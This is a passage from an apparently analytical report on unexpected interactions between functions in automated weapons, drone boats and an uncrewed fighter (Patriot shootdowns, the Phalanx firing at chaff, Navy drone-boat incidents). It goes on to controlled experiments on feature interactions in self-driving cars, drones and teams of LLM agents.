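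In 2003 Patriot's main task was again to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, reported that over 30 days Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight successes and one probable success. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

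That ratio affects how much a crew should trust a label. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never overlooks a real missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would label about four friendly flights and the nine real missiles as missiles, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one in 200 of those labels would be wrong. The Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

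### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded signal to which equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

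The software had based its label on the combination of the flight profile and the missing reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it started to descend. The inquiry concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the label and the launch. If the crew had waited to fire, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

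The battery could also have queried the aircraft through Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry thought this might be connected with the battery's communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. Without that equipment, the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the track as friendly. The late shipment may therefore have weakened both the Mode 1 check and the check against the wider airspace picture, though the two looked separate.

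It is less clear that Mode 1 would have saved the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment most likely failed to reply because it had lost power. If the same supply fed both modes, neither would have replied. The inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor because they made the accident more probable.

The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed, so they could not correct the fault or follow the procedures for flying home without IFF. Some power failures in the IFF equipment triggered no warning in the cockpit. The people who wrote the return procedures had also not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

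US Central Command gave a narrower account than the British inquiry. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army operated it. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented its findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different fixes. A more reliable transponder would have helped this aircraft. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, which the inquiry wanted, would also have protected later aircraft whose transponders failed for other reasons.

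Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started and found it working. A British air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault either. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. A check on the ground cannot reveal a fault that develops in the air, and the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a further check after every take-off. Testers could have found the interaction itself only by flying an aircraft with its IFF switched off down a normal approach path towards a battery loaded with the wartime criteria, and the inquiry's summary mentions no such trial.

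### An order to get ready

In response to the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. The table shows what should happen under this arrangement when the software reports a ballistic missile.

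| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if the operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless the operator stops it |

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala, Iraq. In Hawley's account, a ballistic missile track appeared and the tactical director at the US Patriot battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile destroyed White's aircraft. The director either had not known the batteries' mode or had forgotten it under pressure.

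This is the simplest kind of interaction, because the effect of readying a launcher depended on the engagement mode. With a missile track on the screen, neither automatic mode nor a ready launcher alone would launch a missile, but the two together launched one without further action by the crew. Testing the order to ready the launcher in semi-automatic mode would not have revealed the problem, but testing all four cells in the table would have, and an engineer could have predicted the result from the design.

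A test of the machine alone would still not have shown whether the director would remember which mode the system was in. To learn whether people would keep track of the mode when a missile seemed to be approaching, the Army would have had to rehearse the new precaution with real crews under time pressure. The precaution had been in place for at most ten days when White died.

Accounts differ about what the radars had detected. Hawley writes that there was no ballistic missile, only a false track produced by radar interference. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target, and the seeker found White's aircraft, which happened to be nearby. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and alerted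 the command centre, which made the same error. A second battery made it seconds later. Each report made the operators more confident that the missile was real, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how they had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

Their growing confidence would have been reasonable if the reports had been independent. If each battery has a 1 in 100 chance of reporting a false missile at a given moment, the chance that two independent batteries both do so is 1 in 10,000. If one source of interference affects both radars, or if the second crew expects a missile because of the first report, the chance that both report a false missile may be close to 1 in 100.

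The accounts also describe the order differently. Hawley says the director ordered the launchers to ready, while Central Command says the centre ordered a launch. Someone summarising the events could easily have replaced one order with the other, since both had the same effect in automatic mode. Hawley also says an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile after launch, a judgement Hawley attributes to hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, which may mean only that senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

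Hawley's account explains more, and Hawley doesn't blame the crews, saying that both did what the Army had trained them to do. But Hawley had opposed routine use of the automatic mode since at least 1992, and the crucial detail about the ready order depends on Hawley's account. The mistaken ballistic missile track is better supported, because Central Command and the Defense Science Board also report it.

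### What exercises had already revealed about Patriot

Tests and training exercises had exposed much of this trouble before the war. The Defense Science Board called the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF "not exactly a surprise", since it had appeared in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. Hawley writes that operational tests between the two wars produced some of the same kinds of incident as the shootdowns. Hawley had also warned of such incidents in a 1992 paper on automation in air defence. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

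More testing would therefore not have been enough, because the Army also needed to act on the results. By Hawley's account, it did the opposite after 1991, giving operators less training and putting less experienced crews at the controls.

The Board also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships lacked the communication links and matching methods needed to routinely exchange and match their tracks, although people tended to assume they did so. A battery could be "very much alone". It could launch within a minute of labelling a target, but it had no quick way to receive information that might have corrected the label. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

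After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. This removed the dangerous combination but also most of the protection, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to shoot at it, although no more missiles came after the change.

The Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions. Hawley doubts that this will help much without far better training, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening within seconds. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The Army changed its training, and crews now learn to question the system's labels. But Hawley reported in 2017 that tests of Patriot software upgrades still produced incidents like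 those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. Testers can therefore look for such incidents by including unscripted events.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar identification error over the Red Sea. Within about a minute, it fired two missiles at two American jets, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes the investigation. The first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group, who noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had treated as an incoming cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the event to many problems, some of them systemic. The case suggests that the Board's worry about shared information was still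 justified two decades later, though it does not establish that an automatic function was at fault.

### A gun that fired at a decoy

Patriot's functions affected one another through data and orders, but two American ships off Kuwait on 25 February 1991 affected each other only through what they fired into the air. The battleship USS Missouri had released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through thin metal and crossed a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* describes the incident as part of an investigation into soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium.

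The official account places the burst during an attack on the Missouri by an Iraqi Silkworm missile, which a British destroyer shot down. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* says that the Jarrett did not fire then because the missile was out of range, and places the burst during a false alarm that afternoon. In this version, another British ship saw smoke from a fire ashore and warned of a likely missile. The Missouri released chaff, and the Jarrett's gun locked on to it. The accounts agree on the chaff, the automatic mode and the hits on the Missouri, but differ on whether a missile was in the air when the Jarrett fired.

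The Department of Defense says the Phalanx gun "malfunctioned" but doesn't explain why. That may be right, because drifting chaff should fail the Phalanx's checks on a contact's course and speed. But even if the gun was faulty, it fired at chaff the Missouri had launched to defend itself, so one ship's defence changed what another ship's radar detected.

Neither account describes earlier tests. Testing the Jarrett's gun or the Missouri's chaff alone could not have revealed the problem, because it required two ships with the chaff between them. The Navy could have recreated that arrangement with an unloaded gun, or simulated it for many positions and winds. A rule against firing towards a friendly ship would have protected the Missouri, but it would also have kept the Jarrett's gun from firing at a missile coming from that direction.

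### The drone boat on a tow line

The Missouri and the Jarrett were both where their designers expected warships to be. In June 2025, however, a US Navy drone boat began operating autonomously inside a marina while tied to another vessel.

On the afternoon of 23 June, a support boat was towing the drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a trial. The drone boat's engine started, and the drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled the captain out, apparently unharmed.

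Three accounts of the cause have appeared. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding. The newspaper Dawn printed another account in August, from an anonymous Reuters source. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), in a passage that Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces.

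| Account | What went wrong | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The Navy | The boat received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine | Whether a person or a technical fault produced the command |
| Reuters' source | Software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software | Which software failed, and how much of this applies to June and how much to a collision in July |
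| Manson | An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the autonomy mode | Why the drone boat later turned and sped back towards the support boat |

Manson also reports that the boat's autonomy mode required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, which explains its strange movements. A tow line inside a marina is almost certainly shorter than that, so the boat could not obey the rule however it steered. It sped away, alternately accelerated and slowed, and then swung from side to side in front of the support boat, whose captain had no way to take control of it.

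If Manson is right, this incident involved an interaction between functions as well as an accidental command. It is sensible for a boat to keep 80 metres clear at sea, and to be towed through a crowded harbour with its engine in neutral. The lock was there to prevent the two from happening together, but a remote message could open it. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its current mode prominently, which fits that reading.

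The accounts can all be true. Sending the wrong message is human error, and a design that accepts such a message while the boat is under tow could count as a failure between the external software and the boat. Manson attributes the diagnosis to a safety investigation, which gives it more weight than an anonymous remark. Manson says L3Harris's autonomy software was running. The company replied that the operator did not work there. In a longer version of the Reuters report, published in Dawn, an L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the product's safety.

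The trial was meant to compare autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril on the same type of boat. Open-water tests of distance keeping would not have included a tow line. A tester could have found the problem easily by tying a boat to a dock, limiting its engine power and switching on the autonomy mode. An even simpler check would have been to list every remote message that could open the lock. It is not publicly known whether anyone did either.

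### The collision in July

In another Navy test off California a few weeks later, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly. Reuters reported that a second drone boat ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software problem. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a black boat approaching at speed from the other's starboard side, hitting a wave, riding up over the foredeck and appearing to carry on. Reuters identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive judged by appearance that the stalled boat was Saronic's Corsair and the moving one was BlackSea's GARC.

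The two boats shared a stretch of water, so when one failed, it became an obstacle for the other. Beyond that, the public evidence doesn't establish which functions interacted. The moving boat may have failed to detect a low, motionless hull, it may have relied on a position or speed that the stalled boat had stopped sending, or a person may have been steering the moving boat with collision avoidance switched off. The anonymous source's complaint about communication between onboard and external software fits the second possibility best, but it is too general to rule out the others.

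Each possibility calls for a different test. Engineers could check detection by driving a boat towards an empty hull at several speeds and in several sea states. To check dependence on shared data, they would need to cut off one boat's messages while both boats were moving. Tests in which every boat works properly would miss this second problem, which appears only when one boat fails and another continues its mission.

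After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. The pause is weak evidence about the cause, because an agency may pause a contract as a precaution and Reuters did not report which company's software was controlling either boat at the time. A Pentagon spokesperson described the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

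None of these boats was armed. Manson writes that the people behind Replicator, the programme buying them, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The GARC, the type that Manson says capsized the support boat, has since taken part in a live-fire exercise. An unexpected change of mode on an armed boat could have much worse results.

### The YFQ-42A and its new autopilot

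On 6 April 2026 the YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics traced the cause to a single component, whereas the drone-boat trials involved software from several companies.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that a joint review by the Air Force and General Atomics found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it balances. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* announced on 21 May 2026 that flights had resumed after software changes.

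The company's president, David Alexander, gave a fuller explanation in an interview, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could handle a fighter's sharp turns without overstressing the airframe. The new autopilot protects the airframe by limiting the commands that reach the controls, and the limits have to change with speed.

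Trimble calls the autopilot a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. This type starts with the intended motion and works backwards through a mathematical model of the aircraft to find the control movements that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance point, those movements will be wrong. An error in one calculation can therefore affect everything the autopilot does.

On this evidence, a fault in one part caused the crash. The autopilot did not work as its designers intended, and the remedy was to repair its software. The crash would look more like an interaction if another function, such as the fuel system, had sent the autopilot a figure that was correct for that function's purpose but misleading for the autopilot. General Atomics has published nothing that describes this. The findings also do not link the crash to the functions that would make the aircraft a weapon, such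 as choosing targets or coordinating with other aircraft.

Alexander said that the new autopilot had flown only about 43 times. Even if all of those flights had come before the crash and gone well, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 7%, or one flight in 14, by the rule of three. The standard autopilot's huge flight record could not make up for the small number of flights, because it came from different software on aircraft that flew differently.

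Simulation can often reveal this kind of fault. Engineers can vary the simulated fuel load and balance point and compare the autopilot's figures with the known values. It is unclear from the published accounts how far General Atomics had done this before flying. Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash validated the policy of accepting more risk in testing to reduce it in operations. The policy worked to the extent that the fault destroyed a prototype in a desert before the aircraft was fielded. It will work less well for faults that appear once in a thousand flights, because a short test programme will probably miss them.

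### Counting from cases

None of these accidents yields a failure rate that could be applied to another weapon, because the rate depends on what the accidents are counted against. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, a rate of 18%. Measured against the coalition's 41,000 sorties, the same two losses come to about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate one in a million or lower. All three figures are correct. The first is useful to a commander who wants to know what a launch is likely to hit, and the second to a pilot about to take off.

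The third figure also implies that a clean record in exercises would have proved little about the risk of a mistaken launch in the war. If each of two million observations had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a mistaken launch, the chance of at least one during the war was about 86%. At the same rate, a month of exercises with a few thousand observations would almost certainly have passed without one.

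Accidents become public because they kill someone, sink a vessel or produce a striking video. Patriot's close calls in 1991 presumably outnumbered the shootdowns, so they might have been a better guide to its problems, but they are known only from anecdotes. Interactions that only waste fuel or delay a boat's return are seldom recorded even as anecdotes. This reporting bias can also make autonomous systems look worse than crewed ones. The Maritime Executive pointed out that collisions caused by people happen regularly, while the drone-boat accidents attracted extra attention.

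Secrecy further limits the evidence. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the shootdowns. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reported in February 2004, ten months after White's death, that an Army investigation was still keeping the circumstances secret. Central Command released its summary that December. Public information about the drone boats comes largely from an anonymous source, a brief Navy statement and companies with contracts to protect.

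People can also begin to state uncertain details as fact when they repeat them. The Navy never told DefenseScoop whether a person or a technical fault had produced the inadvertent command in June. Two months later, The Maritime Executive reported that a human participant had sent it. Manson's account suggests that this was correct, but a reader in August 2025 could not have known that.

Hindsight also makes accidents look inevitable. Investigators who know the outcome can pick out the handful of conditions that led to it, but they rarely examine the many times when similar conditions caused no accident. Hawley claims that human factors specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error a system will produce but very weak at predicting how many errors will occur or when, which seems about right.

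A case can prove that a dangerous combination is possible and give testers a specific combination to try. Measuring how much the combination added to the risk would require a matching run with one function off and everything else the same, which a case does not provide. For the Tornado, for example, the same aircraft would have to fly past the same battery again with the Mode 1 codes loaded.

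## Controlled experiments on combined functions in cars, drones and AI agents

Telephone engineers could place the same call twice, first with a service switched off and then with it on, whereas nobody can repeat the Tornado's flight past the battery. They were among the first to study unexpected interactions between functions systematically, and by 1994 the subject had its own international workshop. They define a feature as a unit of functionality that a company can develop separately, such as call forwarding. The feature interaction problem arises when features affect one another's behaviour in ways that surprise the people who built them.

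### One call, two services

Suppose Ann's telephone has call screening, which blocks her calls to any number on a list, and Carl's number is on the list. Ben has set call forwarding to send his calls to Carl. Ann dials Ben.

| | Ben's forwarding off | Ben's forwarding on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's screening off | Ben's phone rings | Carl's phone rings |
| Ann's screening on | Ben's phone rings | Carl's phone rings, although Ann has blocked Carl |

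Screening compares the number Ann dials with her list, and Ben's number is not on it. Forwarding then sends the call to Carl, as Ben asked. Both services work as designed, and Ann ends up talking to Carl. Testing each service separately would not reveal this. If a tester dials Carl from Ann's phone, the exchange refuses the call. If the tester dials Ben from an ordinary phone, the call reaches Carl, as Ben intended.

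Any fix will disappoint someone. The exchange could check Ann's list again after forwarding, but then Ben's forwarding would fail for some callers, and his telephone company might need to see whom Ann has blocked.

In 2014, Bocovich and Atlee, of the University of Waterloo, wrote that the number of potential interactions grows exponentially with the number of features. The patrol boat's five functions can form 26 groups of two or more, while ten functions could form 1,013. Bocovich and Atlee therefore proposed that engineers settle whole classes of conflict at once by choosing one rule for each variable that several features try to set. For a car's acceleration, the rule might be to use the lowest value requested.

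### Four driving features in one car

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for conflicts between the four features of SafeDrive, a self-driving system from the company IEE. Cruise control kept a safe distance from the car ahead, traffic-sign recognition made the car follow traffic signs, pedestrian protection braked for people, and emergency braking braked for other objects. An integration component received commands from all four and selected which ones reached the brake, throttle and steering. IEE's engineers had written two versions of this component, with different priority rules, to resolve the conflicts they knew about.

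The researchers ran both versions in PreScan, a simulator that models the physics of a car and its surroundings. Each test specified the starting positions and speeds of the car, another car ahead of it and a pedestrian, along with the position of a road sign and one of ten levels of fog. A search program looked for settings that would make the car break one of five safety requirements, such as stopping at a stop sign.

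Each requirement had one feature responsible for it, and the researchers repeated the test with only that feature running. They counted an interaction failure only if the car broke the requirement with all four features running but met it with the responsible feature alone.

They compared three ways of guiding the search, running each one 20 times for 12 hours on each version of SafeDrive.

| What the search aimed for | Average failures found, version 1 | Average failures found, version 2 |
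|---|---|---|
| Using every branch of the integration rules | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, while coming close to breaking a requirement | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| The same, while also overriding a feature's safer command | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches exercised every branch of the rules. A test report on the first version could therefore have correctly shown 100% branch coverage even though testing had found, on average, fewer than 0.5 failures. The most successful search favoured tests in which the integration component replaced a safer command with a more dangerous one, such as gentle braking instead of hard braking.

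The researchers picked four of the failures at random and showed them to IEE's engineers. The engineers agreed that interactions had caused all four, said they had not known about these failures, and found ways to change the rules.

These counts don't measure how often the car would fail on the road, because the search targeted failures. The experiment also can't identify which feature caused each failure, since the comparison run switched off three at once. To find out, the researchers would have needed to keep the responsible feature on and test all eight combinations of the other three.

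### Repairing the rules

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, then tried to fix such failures automatically. They used two systems that had the same four kinds of feature and 204 integration rules each. In one failure, a car was following a faster car at over 50 when it reached a speed-limit sign for 50. The cruise-control rule came before the traffic-sign rule, so the car kept up with the one ahead instead of slowing to the limit.

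The repair program, ARIEL, swapped the two rules and increased the distance at which the traffic-sign rule took effect, so that the car had room to slow down. ARIEL never adds rules, but changes the order, thresholds and comparison operators of the existing ones until the system passes every test it has been given.

The first system failed four of its nine tests, and the second failed two of its seven. ARIEL repaired all the failures in all 20 attempts on each system, taking an average of five hours for the first and eleven for the second. A simpler program that made several random changes at a time repaired them all in 12 of 20 attempts on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second.

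The engineers almost always proposed a new rule for each failure the researchers showed them. After seeing ARIEL's repairs, they agreed that changing existing rules was better where possible, because a longer list is harder to maintain and a new rule can introduce new faults. This is a small-scale version of Perrow's objection to added safeguards.

However, the quality of the repairs depends on the tests, and nine tests are very few for 204 rules, even though the developers designed them to use every branch. The 2018 experiment showed that such coverage can reveal little, so a new search for failures in the repaired rules would be a much stronger check.

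### Drone features with opposite commands

An integration rule that picks one feature's command discards the others, which is a problem when a discarded command was also protecting the vehicle. Gafford, Dürschmid and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems*, looked for a compromise between the commands instead. Their drone ran PX4, an open-source autopilot, in the jMAVSim simulator. It had four safety features, one each for staying inside a boundary, keeping away from a pursuing drone, staying above a set altitude in certain regions, and not hitting the ground.

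The researchers measured the margin by which the drone met or missed each requirement, which they called robustness. If the drone must stay at least four metres from its pursuer, a distance of five metres gives a margin of +1 and three metres gives −1. They rescaled the margins so that those in metres could be added to those in seconds, gave extra weight to serious violations, and combined the results into one score. When the features' commands conflicted, the researchers' program tried many velocities between the commanded ones, predicted the result of each, and chose the one with the highest score.

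In the paper's worked example, a pursuer 3.5 metres behind the drone is driving it towards a corner of the permitted area. The boundary feature commands the drone to fly back at two metres a second, straight towards the pursuer. The pursuit feature commands the same speed in the opposite direction, out of the area. The program instead sends the drone sideways. One second later, the drone is well clear of the boundary, but the pursuer is predicted to be only 1.4 metres away.

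The pursuer is closer than before, and far closer than the required four metres. The combined score is still slightly positive, at 0.04, because the full score for the boundary outweighs the violation of the distance requirement. The program has found the best compromise on a scale the engineers chose, and they would need a different scale if the pursuer were carrying explosives.

The researchers tested three ways of settling conflicts from the same 500 random starting conditions, in 1,500 runs. Compared with a fixed priority list, the compromise method raised the overall score by 0.40 standard deviations. It raised the scores for staying within the boundary by 0.74 and for distance from the pursuer by 0.57, but lowered the score for staying clear of the ground by 0.43. The third method scored the commanded actions and chose the best of them. The compromise method was not significantly better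 than this one over whole missions, but its score fell about a fifth less during conflicts.

All four features were available in every run, so the experiment compares ways of resolving conflicts between them and doesn't measure what each feature would do alone. Scores fell sharply during conflicts, but a drone caught between a boundary and a pursuer would also have difficulty with only one feature.

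Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, extended the idea by temporarily relaxing the features' requirements. One of their simulated drones carried a donated organ. When its battery fell below 40%, a landing feature commanded it to land while the delivery planner commanded it to continue. Their program could lower the landing threshold as far as 20%, which gave the drone more time to deliver the organ but left less power for an emergency.

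The researchers tested this drone in 25 random scenarios and a surveillance drone with a pursuer in another 25. On average, relaxing the requirements met the features' combined aims better than a priority list. The researchers had also expected their method to guarantee the relaxed minimum more reliably, but the results did not support this. In its worst run, the surveillance drone violated even the relaxed boundary limit because it had reached a position from which no permitted command could prevent the violation. The researchers concluded that a priority list may be better for functions such as emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable.

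### When the other vehicle also reacts

The pedestrian in SafeDrive's tests followed a preset path and did not respond to the car, whereas real road users and other self-driving cars do. In an example from *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), two cars avoid a collision when one drives itself and the other follows a script, but collide when both drive themselves between the same starting and finishing points.

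The researchers' program, EVITA, searches for traffic scenarios that produce many different interactions with as few cars as possible. It counts an interaction when a car substantially changes its planned path and something nearby probably caused the change. It then sorts these changes by direction and size on a grid. The number of filled cells measures the variety of manoeuvres, not outcomes, because a car that changes lanes in ten different ways may still arrive safely every time.

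The team tested EVITA with FrenetiX, a research system for planning a car's motion, and with Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. EVITA produced more varied interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier tool for testing several self-driving cars together. The cause EVITA assigns to a change in a car's path is less certain, because the car may change its path for another reason while a neighbouring car happens to be close. Rerunning the scenario without the neighbouring car would show whether it caused the change.

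This work concerns interactions between vehicles, while SafeDrive's failures arose from interactions between functions in one car. Both kinds of interaction can matter at once. The two drone boats that collided off California in July 2025 each had several functions, and a test against a scripted boat could have missed what happened when both boats' software was responding.

### Teams of AI agents

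In these studies, an AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Developers combine agents into teams in which, for example, one writes a program and another checks it. The agents exchange messages in ordinary language, so one agent can take another's mistake as an instruction. Armed forces are buying such agents for command posts. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the agents' outputs may conflict when combined, even if each is valid on its own.

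The best-known list of what goes wrong comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they studied more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work, from seven software frameworks, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- Design failures, such as unclear roles or missing constraints.
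- Misalignment between agents, such as a breakdown in communication or conflicting objectives.
- Failures of verification, such as not checking a result properly.

*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the same list as based on a smaller study of five frameworks and 150 tasks, in which human experts labelled the failures. This was probably an earlier stage of the larger study. The paper also reports that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problem. In the larger study, a language model labelled the failures, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the model's labels agreed closely with those of human experts.

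The list helps researchers decide what to look for, but it does not show how many failures teamwork causes, because a single agent can also misread its task or fail to check its work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that working in a team can make existing failures more or less common, and can create new ones. Researchers need to give the same tasks to a single agent to tell these effects apart.

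*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that a single agent with the same tools and information often did as well as a team, or better, at much lower cost. It also cites a 2025 study of agents that debate one another, in which pressure to agree could suppress a correct minority view, a failure that cannot occur with a single agent.

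### Differences that come from chance

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so two versions of a team may perform differently even when the change between them has no effect. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured how large such differences can be. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 100 customer-service tasks twice each under three arrangements. It received either no information about earlier failures, a summary of them at the start, or a warning from the surrounding software whenever it repeated an action from a failed attempt.

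On the first attempt, there were no earlier failures to report, so all three arrangements were equivalent. Yet the second and third differed by 18 percentage points. Their results differed on 36 of the 100 tasks, with one arrangement doing better on 27 and the other on 9. The difference was statistically significant even after correcting for multiple comparisons. In a repeat of the experiment, the gap was three points in the other direction.

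On the second attempt, when information about failures could have helped, all three arrangements succeeded on 54% of tasks. The information may still have had a moderate benefit that the experiment could not detect, because only 8 to 17 tasks provided an informative comparison between any two arrangements.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then looked at ten recently published designs for coordinating agents and found that the reported gains for seven of them were smaller than the gaps they had seen by chance. They did not rerun those designs, and the amount of noise varied in their smaller trials with another model and another kind of task. The comparison therefore casts doubt on the seven gains but does not show that they are false.

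A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a difference of about the same size. If two arrangements each have a 54% chance of success in each of 100 independent attempts, their observed success rates will differ by up to 14 points in 95% of experiments. Measuring an interaction takes four groups of runs instead of two, and with 100 runs in each group, the margin of error is about 20 points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 1,500 runs per group, or 6,000 in all, which is practical in a simulator but not at sea.

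### What a matched run adds

Unlike accident reports, SafeDrive's matched runs compare the full system with the responsible feature running alone from the same starting conditions. The feature could meet its requirement alone, so its failure in the full system depended on the other features.

The comparison still needs care, because switching off a feature changes the rest of the run. Suppose a car with four features hits a pedestrian, but the same car with only pedestrian protection does not. The conflict between features may have disappeared, or the car may have arrived two seconds later, after the pedestrian had crossed. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by repeating both runs with the pedestrian starting a few tenths of a second earlier and later. A real interaction should cause collisions over a range of timings that pedestrian protection alone handles safely.

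Engineers can also use matched runs to check whether a fix, such as the order that put Patriot's launchers on standby, creates a new danger.

### From simulated cars to weapons

In the patrol boat, as in SafeDrive, several functions send commands to the same actuators, and rules decide which commands take effect. IEE's engineers knew their system and had already written rules for the conflicts they expected, yet a half-day search found several more. The patrol boat's designers would probably miss some conflicts too, since there is no obvious reason why weapon designers would anticipate them better.

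The experiments cover the four kinds of interaction unevenly.

| Kind of interaction | Where the experiments tested it | What a weapon adds |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting commands | Ben Abdessalem and colleagues; Gafford and colleagues | Commands to fire, which nobody can reverse |
| Data passed from one function to another | Teams of AI agents, through messages | Labels based on radar, cameras and identification signals |
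| Shared resources | Not tested; the SafeDrive study excluded failures caused by software architecture | Processors, batteries and radio channels under heavy load |
| Changes to the surroundings | Cavaleri and colleagues | Decoys, jamming and people who react to being threatened |

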